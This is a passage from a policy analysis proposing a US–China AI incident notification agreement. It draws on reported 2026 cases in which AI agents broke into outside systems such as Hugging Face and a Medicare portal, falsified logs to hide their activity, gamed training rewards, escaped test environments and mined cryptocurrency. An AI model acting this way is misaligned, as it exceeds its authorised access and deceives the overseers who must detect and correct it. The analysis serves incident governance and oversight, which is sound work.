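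| Public heard whose agents they were | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| Detailed account or documents | 26 August (46 days) | 23 November (157 days) |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote to the Australians at least 29 days after its staff recorded the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the break-in.

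OpenAI had earlier warnings in the Hugging Face case too. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents, and the people on duty decided the test could continue. About a month before that, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes these dates from the company's report of 26 August, in which OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

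### Incidents that took months to surface

Other developers were also slow to publish. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest case happened at least 91 days before the disclosure. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during testing in May, at least 93 days earlier. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such a case this year, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The companies may have told the victims before they published.

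OpenAI kept another incident to itself until journalists found it. Earlier in the year, a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, an incident Fortune (2026) describes as closely parallel to the attack on Hugging Face. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face incident as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. It had treated the wiki incident as another case of misalignment, or unintended behaviour by a model, a problem it had already described in its research, according to SiliconANGLE. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes an OpenAI statement that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. A company could therefore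 leave out an incident by putting it in a different category, even if the effect on the victim was much the same. A warning trigger based on what happened to the victim's systems would be harder to avoid than one based on the developer's diagnosis.

### If Washington had to report the accident

If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Article 2 of the 1971 agreement, read literally, would not have applied, because it concerns incidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. A modern version could require notice when an AI agent enters the other country's systems by accident, without authority or for unexplained reasons, and this could create a risk of war. The United States government would have to give the notice, as governments did under the 1971 agreement, even though the agents belonged to a private company.

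Washington could reasonably have decided that it had no duty to warn. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models is serious, but it probably would not start a war. The same agents inside a military network or a power grid's control system could well cause a dangerous crisis. OpenAI had not picked Hugging Face as a target, so under this wording the duty to warn would depend on where the agents happened to go.

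A lower threshold would solve that problem but not the delay in discovering an attack. The negotiators of 1971 could assume that a government would learn quickly of an accident with its own weapons. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had attacked anyone, and Washington could hardly have known sooner. By 20 July the victim had already announced the break-in.

Chinese investigators would meanwhile have had to draw their own conclusions. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack, which mostly took place over a single weekend. Officials in Beijing who saw a similar log would probably have suspected American intelligence, and a message on 20 July blaming a runaway test would have sounded like an excuse.

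They would then have waited another 37 days for the evidence. On 26 August OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study risks from AI, published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the June alert, so Beijing would have had only OpenAI's word about the alert. It also might not have regarded two American groups working at OpenAI's request as independent.

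### If Beijing had to ask about the intruder

A duty like Article 3, which covers unidentified objects, would instead require Beijing to tell Washington about an unexplained intruder in a Chinese network.

This would have helped more than a version of Article 2. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, it could have raised the alarm by 16 July, and Beijing could have sent a question that day, four days before OpenAI identified its agents. Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not who was behind it, and OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know they had attacked Hugging Face. With the victim's name and the dates, American officials could have asked the few companies able to run such agents to search their records for those details, which is much less work than looking through everything for signs of trouble.

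Such a duty would have to cover far more than missile warning systems, but extending it to every unexplained intrusion would be impractical, since criminals and spies break into networks all the time. Beijing would also have to admit to a break-in and reveal some of what it had detected. If it already believed that American spies were responsible, it would see no point in asking Washington.

An honest answer might also have been slow. In September OpenAI expected its review of past agent activity to take months, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI agents accessed US government sites*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said disclosure was delayed partly because the company had to analyse petabytes of logs.

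Outside investigators also had trouble tracing agents. Transluce, an American research lab, found agents misusing the websites of several American government bodies but could not clearly trace all of the activity to OpenAI, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. If Beijing had asked about agents like these, the truthful reply for some time would have been that nobody knew whose they were. That reply would have been hard to distinguish from Moscow's 2016 denials.

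### If Beijing could complain as the navies did

Under the 1972 agreement, a captain could complain as soon as he had reported a dangerous manoeuvre, because he could see which navy the other ship belonged to. Hugging Face could not tell who had sent the agents, so a Chinese victim in its place could not have complained about OpenAI until 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

After that it would have had a strong case, since it would have held its own records and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. The records would need checking, because the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. A Soviet destroyer could not alter an American film of its approach. The victim would also need a rule to cite. A simple one would be that a developer's agents must not enter a computer system without its owner's permission, which would cover the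 wiki, Hugging Face and Medicare cases.

The harder problem is who would receive the complaint. An American admiral who heard a Soviet complaint about a ship could get procedures changed because the ship belonged to his own navy. No American official commands OpenAI's agents. An official could pass a complaint on to the company, but domestic law would determine whether he could do more. Pedrozo objected to a naval agreement with China on similar grounds, since much of the harassment came from boats that the Chinese navy did not control.

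A regular meeting would still have been useful. OpenAI disclosed in its August report that the agents had also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account at another service. It found that its own training may have reinforced the behaviour, because some agents earned rewards after using methods their developers had not intended. A Chinese delegation could have asked what OpenAI had changed in its training, and asked again a year later if the break-ins continued. Lehman said the American navy got one kind of Soviet harassment to stop this way.

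### If OpenAI had announced the test in advance

OpenAI had planned the cybersecurity test but not the break-in. An American official could therefore have sent Beijing a notice modelled on the 1988 agreement, giving the dates of the test, the company and the general type of model. But the notice would have had no useful entry for the impact area. OpenAI had intended the test to stay inside an isolated environment, so an honest official would have told Beijing to expect no effects outside it.

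The same difficulty arose with one of OpenAI's contractors. On 29 July Irregular, which tests models for the company, reported that OpenAI models had reached the public internet during an exercise. According to OpenAI, the organisers had invented a target whose name happened to match a real internet domain. They could not have warned the domain's owner because they did not know that the test could reach it. Like a missile that strays after an announced launch, a test that escapes is an accident, so any duty to report it has to come from a rule on accidents.

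Advance notice would still have told Chinese investigators whom to ask. On 13 July they would have had an intruder and a list of the hazardous tests under way, with OpenAI on it, and a telephone call could have saved up to seven days. But a real attacker could strike during an announced test and let the developer take the blame, and developers would be giving rivals a schedule of their work. Governments would also have to limit notices to a few kinds of test, such as those in which models look for security weaknesses, because nobody could read a notice for each of the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed.

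### The Medicare case under each rule

Suppose the agent had entered a portal run by China's national health insurance system. The portal, like the Australian one, holds statistics rather than patients' records, and the Chinese government notices nothing.

Under a rule like Article 2, which requires notice only when there is a risk of war, Washington owes no notice, because an intrusion involving medical spending figures would not start a war and Beijing has not seen it. If the rule instead covers any unauthorised entry, Washington owes notice only once it learns of the break-in. If OpenAI had told American officials on 12 August and they had written to Beijing that day, the Chinese would have heard 54 days after the event instead of 83. The rule could not have shortened the delay further, because OpenAI had not found the break-in in its own records during those 54 days.

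A rule like Article 3 would have produced no notification, since it depends on the victim detecting something. Advance notice would not have helped either, because the agent was doing ordinary research that no sensible list of hazardous tests would have included.

The complaint suits this case much better than the others. By 10 September the victim knew who was responsible, and OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Albanese made such a complaint when he conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to Altman. But he complained to a company's chief executive after the damage was done, and neither man had an agreed procedure to follow. In the Chinese version, where the break-in is at a government ministry, the Chinese government would probably demand an answer from Washington rather than complain to a foreign company.

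The Australian documents also show how a notice can be delayed. OpenAI emailed its notice of a "security vulnerability" to an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. The agency's security team first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The launch notices agreed in 1988 go to an office whose staff expect them. A notice sent to a public inbox in Beijing could sit unread while another ministry finds the intruder and draws its own conclusions.

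Australian officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Chinese officials would probably mind this even more. If American companies publish on their own timetable, the U.S. government may have little time to warn China before the news is public.

### Chinese developers and Chinese victims

There seems to be no public case of an agent from a Chinese developer breaking into an outside organisation, or of an American agent breaking into a Chinese one. Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents, interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the Chinese industry, and found no evidence that Chinese agents had escaped to the wider internet on their own, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*.

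The lack of public reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Chinese companies disclose less than American ones and face less scrutiny from the press and their own employees. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that incidents in China might go unreported. Even in the United States, the wiki case became public only because employees talked to journalists. There may also be a Chinese victim of an American agent that the public doesn't know about, since OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties.

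The closest Chinese cases come from tests and training. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in September that some agents in its training system had tried to get answers through unintended channels, according to The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*. Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits* reports that ROME, an agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, contacted an outside computer and began mining cryptocurrency before security systems stopped it. There is no evidence that ROME stayed on the outside machine. A rule on any unauthorised contact with an outside computer would cover ROME, but a rule on break-ins might not.

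Frontier Security, an American firm, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment built by the British government's AI Security Institute but did not try to attack anyone. Moonshot has released the model's weights, the files needed to run it, for anyone to download, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

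Bessent described the AI line as one on which each country reports incidents with "its" models. If Kimi K3 had gone on to break into an American hospital, that description would seem to make Beijing responsible for giving notice. But Moonshot and the Chinese government might not have known about the test. The 1971 agreement could place the duty on the owner of a nuclear weapon because the owner also controlled it. For a model that anyone can download, it would make more sense to place the duty on the country where the person running it was based, which in this case was the United States.

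## What an AI incident agreement would have to settle

Negotiators writing rules for the AI incident line could borrow much from the three US–Soviet agreements and the 1986 convention on reactor accidents. The table compares these agreements with what officials have said about the line so far.

| | 1971: nuclear accidents | 1972: incidents at sea | 1986: reactor accidents | 1988: missile launches | 2026: AI incident line |
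|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible nuclear detonation or unidentified objects on warning systems, if there is a risk of nuclear war; also launches towards the other side | A breach of the rules for ships and aircraft | A release of radioactivity that could matter to another country | Any planned launch of an ICBM or SLBM | A "serious" incident, undefined |
| Who judges it | In practice, the government that knows of the event | The captain who saw the breach | The government responsible for the plant | The launching government, which has almost nothing to judge | Unsettled |
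| Deadline | "Immediately" | None in the agreement for complaints; the US Navy wants a full report within 15 working days | "Forthwith" | At least 24 hours before launch | "Promptly" |
| Channel | Hotline | Naval attachés | The IAEA and the countries affected | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Not announced |
| Independent detection | Good for missiles, poor for accidents on land | Good, because both crews are there | Good, because neighbours can measure radiation | Good, because satellites see the launch | Poor: a victim may find an intruder without learning whose it is |
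| Review | Only if both sides agree | Every year | No regular review; disputes can go to arbitration or a court | Only if both sides agree, though the centers' staff meet yearly | Unsettled |

The 1972 and 1988 agreements have the best record of use, and both have triggers that take little judgement to recognise. Under the 1971 agreement, officials had to guess how the other side would react to an accident, and no accident notice under it is publicly known. So far, the threshold for reporting an AI incident looks more like the one in the 1971 agreement.

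### The trigger

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offer a starting definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They define an AI incident as a single event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

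The definition suits their proposal, in which every notice is voluntary. It would work less well if notice were mandatory, because an official would have to decide within hours whether an incident needed a large response. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal might both have failed that test. The following draft requires less judgement.

An AI incident agreement could require each party to notify the other within 24 hours after its government learns of either of two unauthorized acts by one or more AI agents run by a company or private person in its territory. The first is entering a computer system in the other party's territory and reading, copying or changing anything not open to the public. The second is agents copying themselves to a computer, in any country, that the person running them cannot shut down. A party that suspects an AI agent of an unexplained intrusion could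 ask the other about it, and the other would have to reply within 72 hours and state what it has checked. Either party could also choose to notify the other of any other event or finding that involves AI and could endanger people in the other's territory.

Whether paragraph 1 applies depends on what the agents did to a computer, not on whether anyone intended it or whether the developer would call it a security incident or misalignment. The duty to notify falls on the country where the operator is, because the developer of a model that anyone can download may not know about the incident.

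The words "one or more" are there because an attacker can divide the work. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* describes an attack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split a large operation into small tasks that looked harmless to Anthropic's model, Claude. The article argues that draft European guidelines would not clearly require such a case to be reported, because no single task amounts to an incident.

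Paragraph 1 covers only companies and private persons because both governments spy on each other's networks, and neither would report its own operations. The navies made a similar allowance in 1972, when they regulated surveillance without banning it. This limit also excludes military accidents. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagined an American autonomous weapon malfunctioning in the South China Sea while Washington tried to assure the Chinese military that nobody had ordered its actions. Under the draft, that message would be voluntary.

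If an American company's agent got into a Chinese server and copied files without damaging anything, paragraph 1(a) would require a notice. That trigger is close to the one Triolo expected and much lower than Chan's threshold of serious physical or economic harm. It could produce too many notices, but an agent that loaded a public page or stopped at a login screen would not count. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties about its agents. Even if all of them had been Chinese, an office could have read every notice.

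If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, paragraph 1 would have gained Beijing little, because OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility a day after it identified its agents. Paragraph 2 could have worked faster, because a question sent on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the break-in, would have required an answer by 19 July. The answer might only have been that five companies were searching their records and none had finished, but Beijing would have known that a search was under way and where.

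**A model that copies itself.** Suppose a model in a Chinese laboratory copies its own weights to rented servers in a third country and changes the passwords. No American has lost anything yet, so 1(a) does not apply, but 1(b) does. Once notified, American officials could warn cloud companies and would have an explanation if the copy turned up in an American network. ROME, the agent linked to Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency, would not have met 1(b), since there is no evidence that it stayed on the outside machine. Nor does 1(b) cover the theft of a model's weights by people. Elmgren and Koh would include such thefts, but the draft leaves them to the voluntary paragraph because a government that suspected the other side of the theft would not report it.

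**A dangerous finding with no victim.** Suppose an American company finds in a test that its model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. No agent has entered or copied itself to anything, so paragraph 1 requires nothing. A good argument for telling Beijing is that a Chinese model may soon be able to do the same. But a duty to report would make each side reveal what its best models can do, and neither could tell whether the other was complying. Paragraph 3 instead lets a government send a short warning that names the kind of danger but not the method.

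### What companies must report at home

The draft's 24-hour period starts when a government learns of the incident, but a company may have known for weeks. The agreement's usefulness therefore depends on domestic rules that require companies to report incidents to their own governments.

The United States has no federal duty of this kind. Bills that would create one have stalled in Congress, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026, commits them to find and fix safety problems but does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report break-ins and other incidents, but it is not a regulator.

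California and New York have gone further. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same list of incidents with a shorter deadline, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary.

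DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition of a serious incident in the European Union's AI Act and notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the reporting duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also accept exact deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, summarises. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, reports in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* that China's frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents.

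| | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights or after loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage); or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, police or another suitable authority |
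| New York (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has happened; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, as in California |
| European Union | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, by severity | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
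| China | Serious incidents | Rapidly | Several agencies share oversight |

These thresholds would probably have missed the break-ins of 2026. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars. The agents tried to falsify logs, so a prosecutor might cite the provision on deception, but OpenAI could answer that the episode did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even the deception argument is hard to make in the Medicare case. California encourages companies to report incidents involving less powerful models, but it has no similar provision for less serious incidents.

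Reports made to the states may also never reach the federal government. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass them on but does not have to, and it must first give strong weight to trade secrets and national security. New York's office has similar discretion. A report could therefore arrive in Sacramento on the fifteenth day and never reach the officials who run the line to Beijing.

A federal rule could fix this if its trigger were at least as broad as paragraph 1 and it required companies to notify one office within perhaps a day. Both state laws let the state accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard, so companies would not have to meet different thresholds for the same event.

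New York's law also requires every large developer to give the state the names of three people who will respond to inquiries from the state office or other government bodies. With such a list, a federal official who received a question from Beijing could call the right companies that night.

China's government has great power over technology companies, and according to Delo it recently sent officials to the country's AI laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. But oversight is split among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others. Many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. A Chinese company could report an incident quickly to one agency while another agency handled the line to Washington.

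Elmgren and Koh argue that the two countries should not wait for these systems to mature, since negotiating a channel also takes time. They are right about questions and voluntary notices, which require only officials who can reach the companies. A binding 24-hour duty is harder to justify before a government has a reliable way to learn of incidents, because it could comply without sending notice of those it never learned about.

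### What could reveal a missing notice

Satellites reveal an unannounced missile launch, but nothing comparable watches the inside of an AI laboratory.

For a break-in, the nearest equivalent is the victim's records, which were enough at Hugging Face but not at the Medicare portal. Outside researchers sometimes find traces too, but may not be able to tell whose agents left them. A model that copies itself has to run on somebody's computer, and the owner may notice the bill.

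Employees are the most likely source of information about events inside a company, and they exposed the wiki incident. California's law protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority that it has broken the law, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

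These protections help Washington learn of an incident that a company has not disclosed. They do little to help Beijing learn of it if Washington withholds the information, because the law does not protect an employee who reports to a foreign government.

Published statistics might help a little. From January 2027, California must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must start a year later. If a report counted six cases and Beijing had received one notice, Chinese officials could ask about the other five at a review meeting. But the comparison would be meaningful only if the state laws and the agreement used the same trigger, and the states must omit anything that would compromise national security.

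China's failure to report an incident would be harder to notice, because companies there disclose less. An American negotiator could reasonably object that leaks would expose Washington's failures and not Beijing's. This is one reason to require notice only of break-ins and escaped copies, which leave traces on machines outside the laboratory. Either side could hide other kinds of incident for years, as Moscow did with the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk.

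The agreement could also require each government to make developers keep their agents' logs for a set period, say two years. Neither side would see the other's logs, but a government that received a question months later could still find the answer, and a company that had deleted its records would have to explain why to its own government.

### What a notice can leave out

Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, proposed two limits on US–China talks about AI safety. Neither side should explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge, in fields such as biology, that developers feed into models. It also advised Washington to work closely with developers so that officials would not give away secrets by accident, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

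A notice can respect both limits and still be useful. An invented example, for a break-in like the Medicare case at a Chinese agency, might read:

> An AI agent run by an American company entered your health insurance statistics portal on 18 June between 14:10 and 14:55 UTC, from the two internet addresses below. It copied spending tables. The company found this on 12 August and has since blocked the agent from your network. We know of no other system it entered. A technical contact is available now. We will write again by 15 August.

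A Chinese investigator could check the times and addresses against the portal's own logs, whereas Washington had no such way to check Moscow's denial in 2016. The notice does not name the model, describe its training or explain how the company searched its records.

The hardest detail to handle is how the agent got in. The victim needs this information to repair the system. But if the weakness is in software that thousands of organisations use, the notice also gives the other government a way into all of them, including American ones. The sender could tell the software's maker first and hold back the detail until a repair is available, but this would leave the victim exposed for a few more days.

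If a model has copied itself, the sender could give the size of its files and a hash of them. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anything in the file changes. The receiver could then search for an exact match without learning what the model can do. The search would miss a copy that had altered its own files.

Even a careful notice reveals something an AI agent was able to do. If an American company has already published the incident, the notice gives away little more. Chinese companies publish less, so Beijing would give away more with each notice and may want fewer of them.

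The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. A report is a formal, generally one-way notification to a government, triggered by a specific event that meets defined criteria. Sharing is informal and continuous, and the participants decide what is useful. Separating the two would also help with secrecy, because the line could carry short notices with fixed contents and officials could leave the lessons for meetings, where they have time to ask their own laboratories what they may discuss.

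The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, and an AI incident agreement should include a similar sentence. Without one, a government's lawyers would probably remove the most useful parts of every notice.

### Staff, meetings and trade disputes

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department should run the American end of the line, because it already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. That center's director is a State Department official, and its deputy is a senior military officer. In an AI version, the deputy would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models. CAISI already has testing agreements with the main American laboratories, so its staff would know whom to call. But by Delo's figures, CAISI's yearly budget is only $15 million, compared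 with nearly $90 million for the British AI Security Institute.

One proposal for the Chinese side is to have the Foreign Ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration, or to make the Cyberspace Administration the lead host, which would connect the line directly to technical experts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating advanced models, which makes both choices harder. It counts at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and armed services with a stake in the subject. If the office answering the line had no authority over the others, it would have to pass messages on and wait for a response.

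Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies at both ends of the channel because China tends to cut military contacts when relations sour. It cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. The Cold War record does not show that military channels are generally unreliable, since the Russian end of the missile notification system is in the Defence Ministry and kept working through the war in Ukraine. But Elmgren and Koh's evidence is more relevant to China than the Russian case is.

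Existing lines between Washington and Beijing would be poor substitutes for a new one. A call on the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice, but the draft clause allows only 24 hours to notify the other side of an incident. Elmgren and Koh want officials to use the new line for routine exchanges between emergencies, so that staff on both sides know the procedure and each other. A weekly test message and a yearly review meeting would be a modest start.

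Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the 1998 military maritime agreement because regular meetings and a narrow scope have kept those talks going. The maritime talks have a mixed record, however, since they have not settled the dispute over surveillance off China's coast. An AI dialogue has a better chance of reaching agreement because neither government openly defends a right for runaway AI agents to enter the other's computers.

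Export controls would be the most likely cause of an interruption. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent left chip controls out of the proposal he made in New York. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would also exclude open-source policy and China's access to American models from negotiations.

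A dispute can disrupt the talks even if it is left off the agenda. The Chinese commerce ministry, which announced that follow-up work on AI would stay within the trade mechanism, threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions in November, according to The Straits Times. The trade truce expires in January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the relationship. If the truce fails, the officials who must retaliate will also be responsible for the AI line. A separate signed text would give the line some protection, especially if it had no expiry date and required a year's notice to leave, like the 1988 agreement.

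### Proposals from American and Chinese researchers

In 2024, before the break-ins, Ruhl proposed a US–China "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" based on the 1971 model. It could also require notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. Notice of training runs would show a rival when to expect a stronger model and do little to explain an accident.

Most of the newer proposals are narrower. Elmgren and Koh want a channel for two countries only, with no enforceable commitments. It would cover shared risks such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals or terrorists, and exclude arguments over blame and clearly hostile state attacks. They think this is politically feasible because both governments have become worried at about the same time. The limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington, and China's national emergency plan of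 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Chinese researchers have proposed much the same, usually in stages. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would first have the relevant agencies name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a proper crisis channel. Her list of subjects covers major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, serious cyber events involving AI, large failures in critical infrastructure, and notices of vulnerabilities. This list is wider than paragraph 1 of the draft, and most of it would fall under the voluntary paragraph.

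Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities understand the risks, while governments have the power to act. A government contact point without engineers would lack that understanding. She recommends regular links between officials and experts, along with meetings in third countries where researchers can talk without risking visa trouble later. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. The United States imposed new sanctions in November, three days before the presidents met.

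Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the two sides to exchange incident reports on equal terms. She wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, according to the AI Safety in China newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. An American draft that simply copied California's thresholds would run into that objection. Cai also wants developing countries to have a say in AI governance, which is hard to reconcile with a line between two capitals. An article in the state newspaper China Daily proposed that technical researchers begin by jointly tracking incidents and vulnerabilities, an approach modeled on Cold War cooperation between American and Soviet laboratories.

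The United States and China may have enough common ground for joint definitions. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents on AI, in their original languages, and found areas of strong and moderate overlap. This overlap is weaker evidence that the two governments would agree on when a message is compulsory, because a document can list a risk without obliging anyone to act on it.

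The proposals differ most on whether notices should be compulsory. Elmgren and Koh argue that they should not be, while the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two sides to agree on consequences for a government that fails to report. Both positions have some historical support. Gorbachev's message about K-219 was probably voluntary, while the compulsory launch notices of 1988 have lasted because their trigger is narrow and easy to check. The draft therefore makes two kinds of notice compulsory and leaves the others to each government's discretion.

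### Objections to an agreement

Some American officials will object that regular notices might show Beijing which laboratories have the most capable agents and which have the weakest controls. This concern is serious for dangerous findings, and the draft makes notices about those voluntary. It is weaker for break-ins, because the Chinese victim may already have records of what the agent did. A notice would mainly add that the agent belonged to a company rather than the US government, which Washington would want Beijing to believe.

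A government could also abuse the procedure by breaking into a network through a private contractor and then reporting it as an accident. The notice would not prove that the break-in was accidental, and the draft does not oblige the receiver to accept it. The receiver could compare the account with its own logs. An agent that wandered through a network would leave different records from one that went straight to a missile designer's files, though a skilled attacker could imitate wandering. Review meetings would help more over time, since a country that reported the same kind of accident every few months would have trouble maintaining that they were accidents.

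Companies might become careless for a similar reason, if they came to believe that giving notice would excuse them from liability. The agreement should therefore state that notifying the other government does not affect anyone's liability at home. Existing penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are for failing to report an incident, and would not make a company's tests any safer.

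Either side could use a notice as propaganda, much as Odom suspected Brezhnev of using the NORAD alarm in 1979. The launch notices avoid the problem because both governments keep them confidential, and an AI agreement could have the same rule. That rule would not bind American companies, which publish on their own schedule, and once OpenAI has admitted to a break-in, Chinese newspapers can write about it without a leaked notice.

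The best-supported objection is that Beijing may not answer. According to Elmgren and Koh, it did not answer calls on its hotline with Washington after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the Hainan collision in 2001. China did not use the defence telephone link during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a failed call to the Chinese military as a sign of what could happen in an AI crisis. Ruhl concedes the point but argues that it makes building a habit of using hotlines more urgent. He adds that the link seems to have worked in 2020, when the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly reassured his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming.

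ChinaTalk also cites the 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The promise did not last, partly because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. Paragraph 1 of the draft avoids the question of intent, but it cannot ensure that either side will make or answer a call.

Written notices reduce the problem. A text sent to an office that is open all night works as long as somebody reads it, even if the receiving government is too angry to reply, and the launch notices of 1988 need no reply. Questions under paragraph 2 are more vulnerable because they need an answer. An innocent government that refused to answer for political reasons would look guilty, and its silence could make a crisis worse than if nobody had asked. The rules could at least require the duty officer to confirm receipt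 without asking a superior, so that the sender would know whether the question had arrived.
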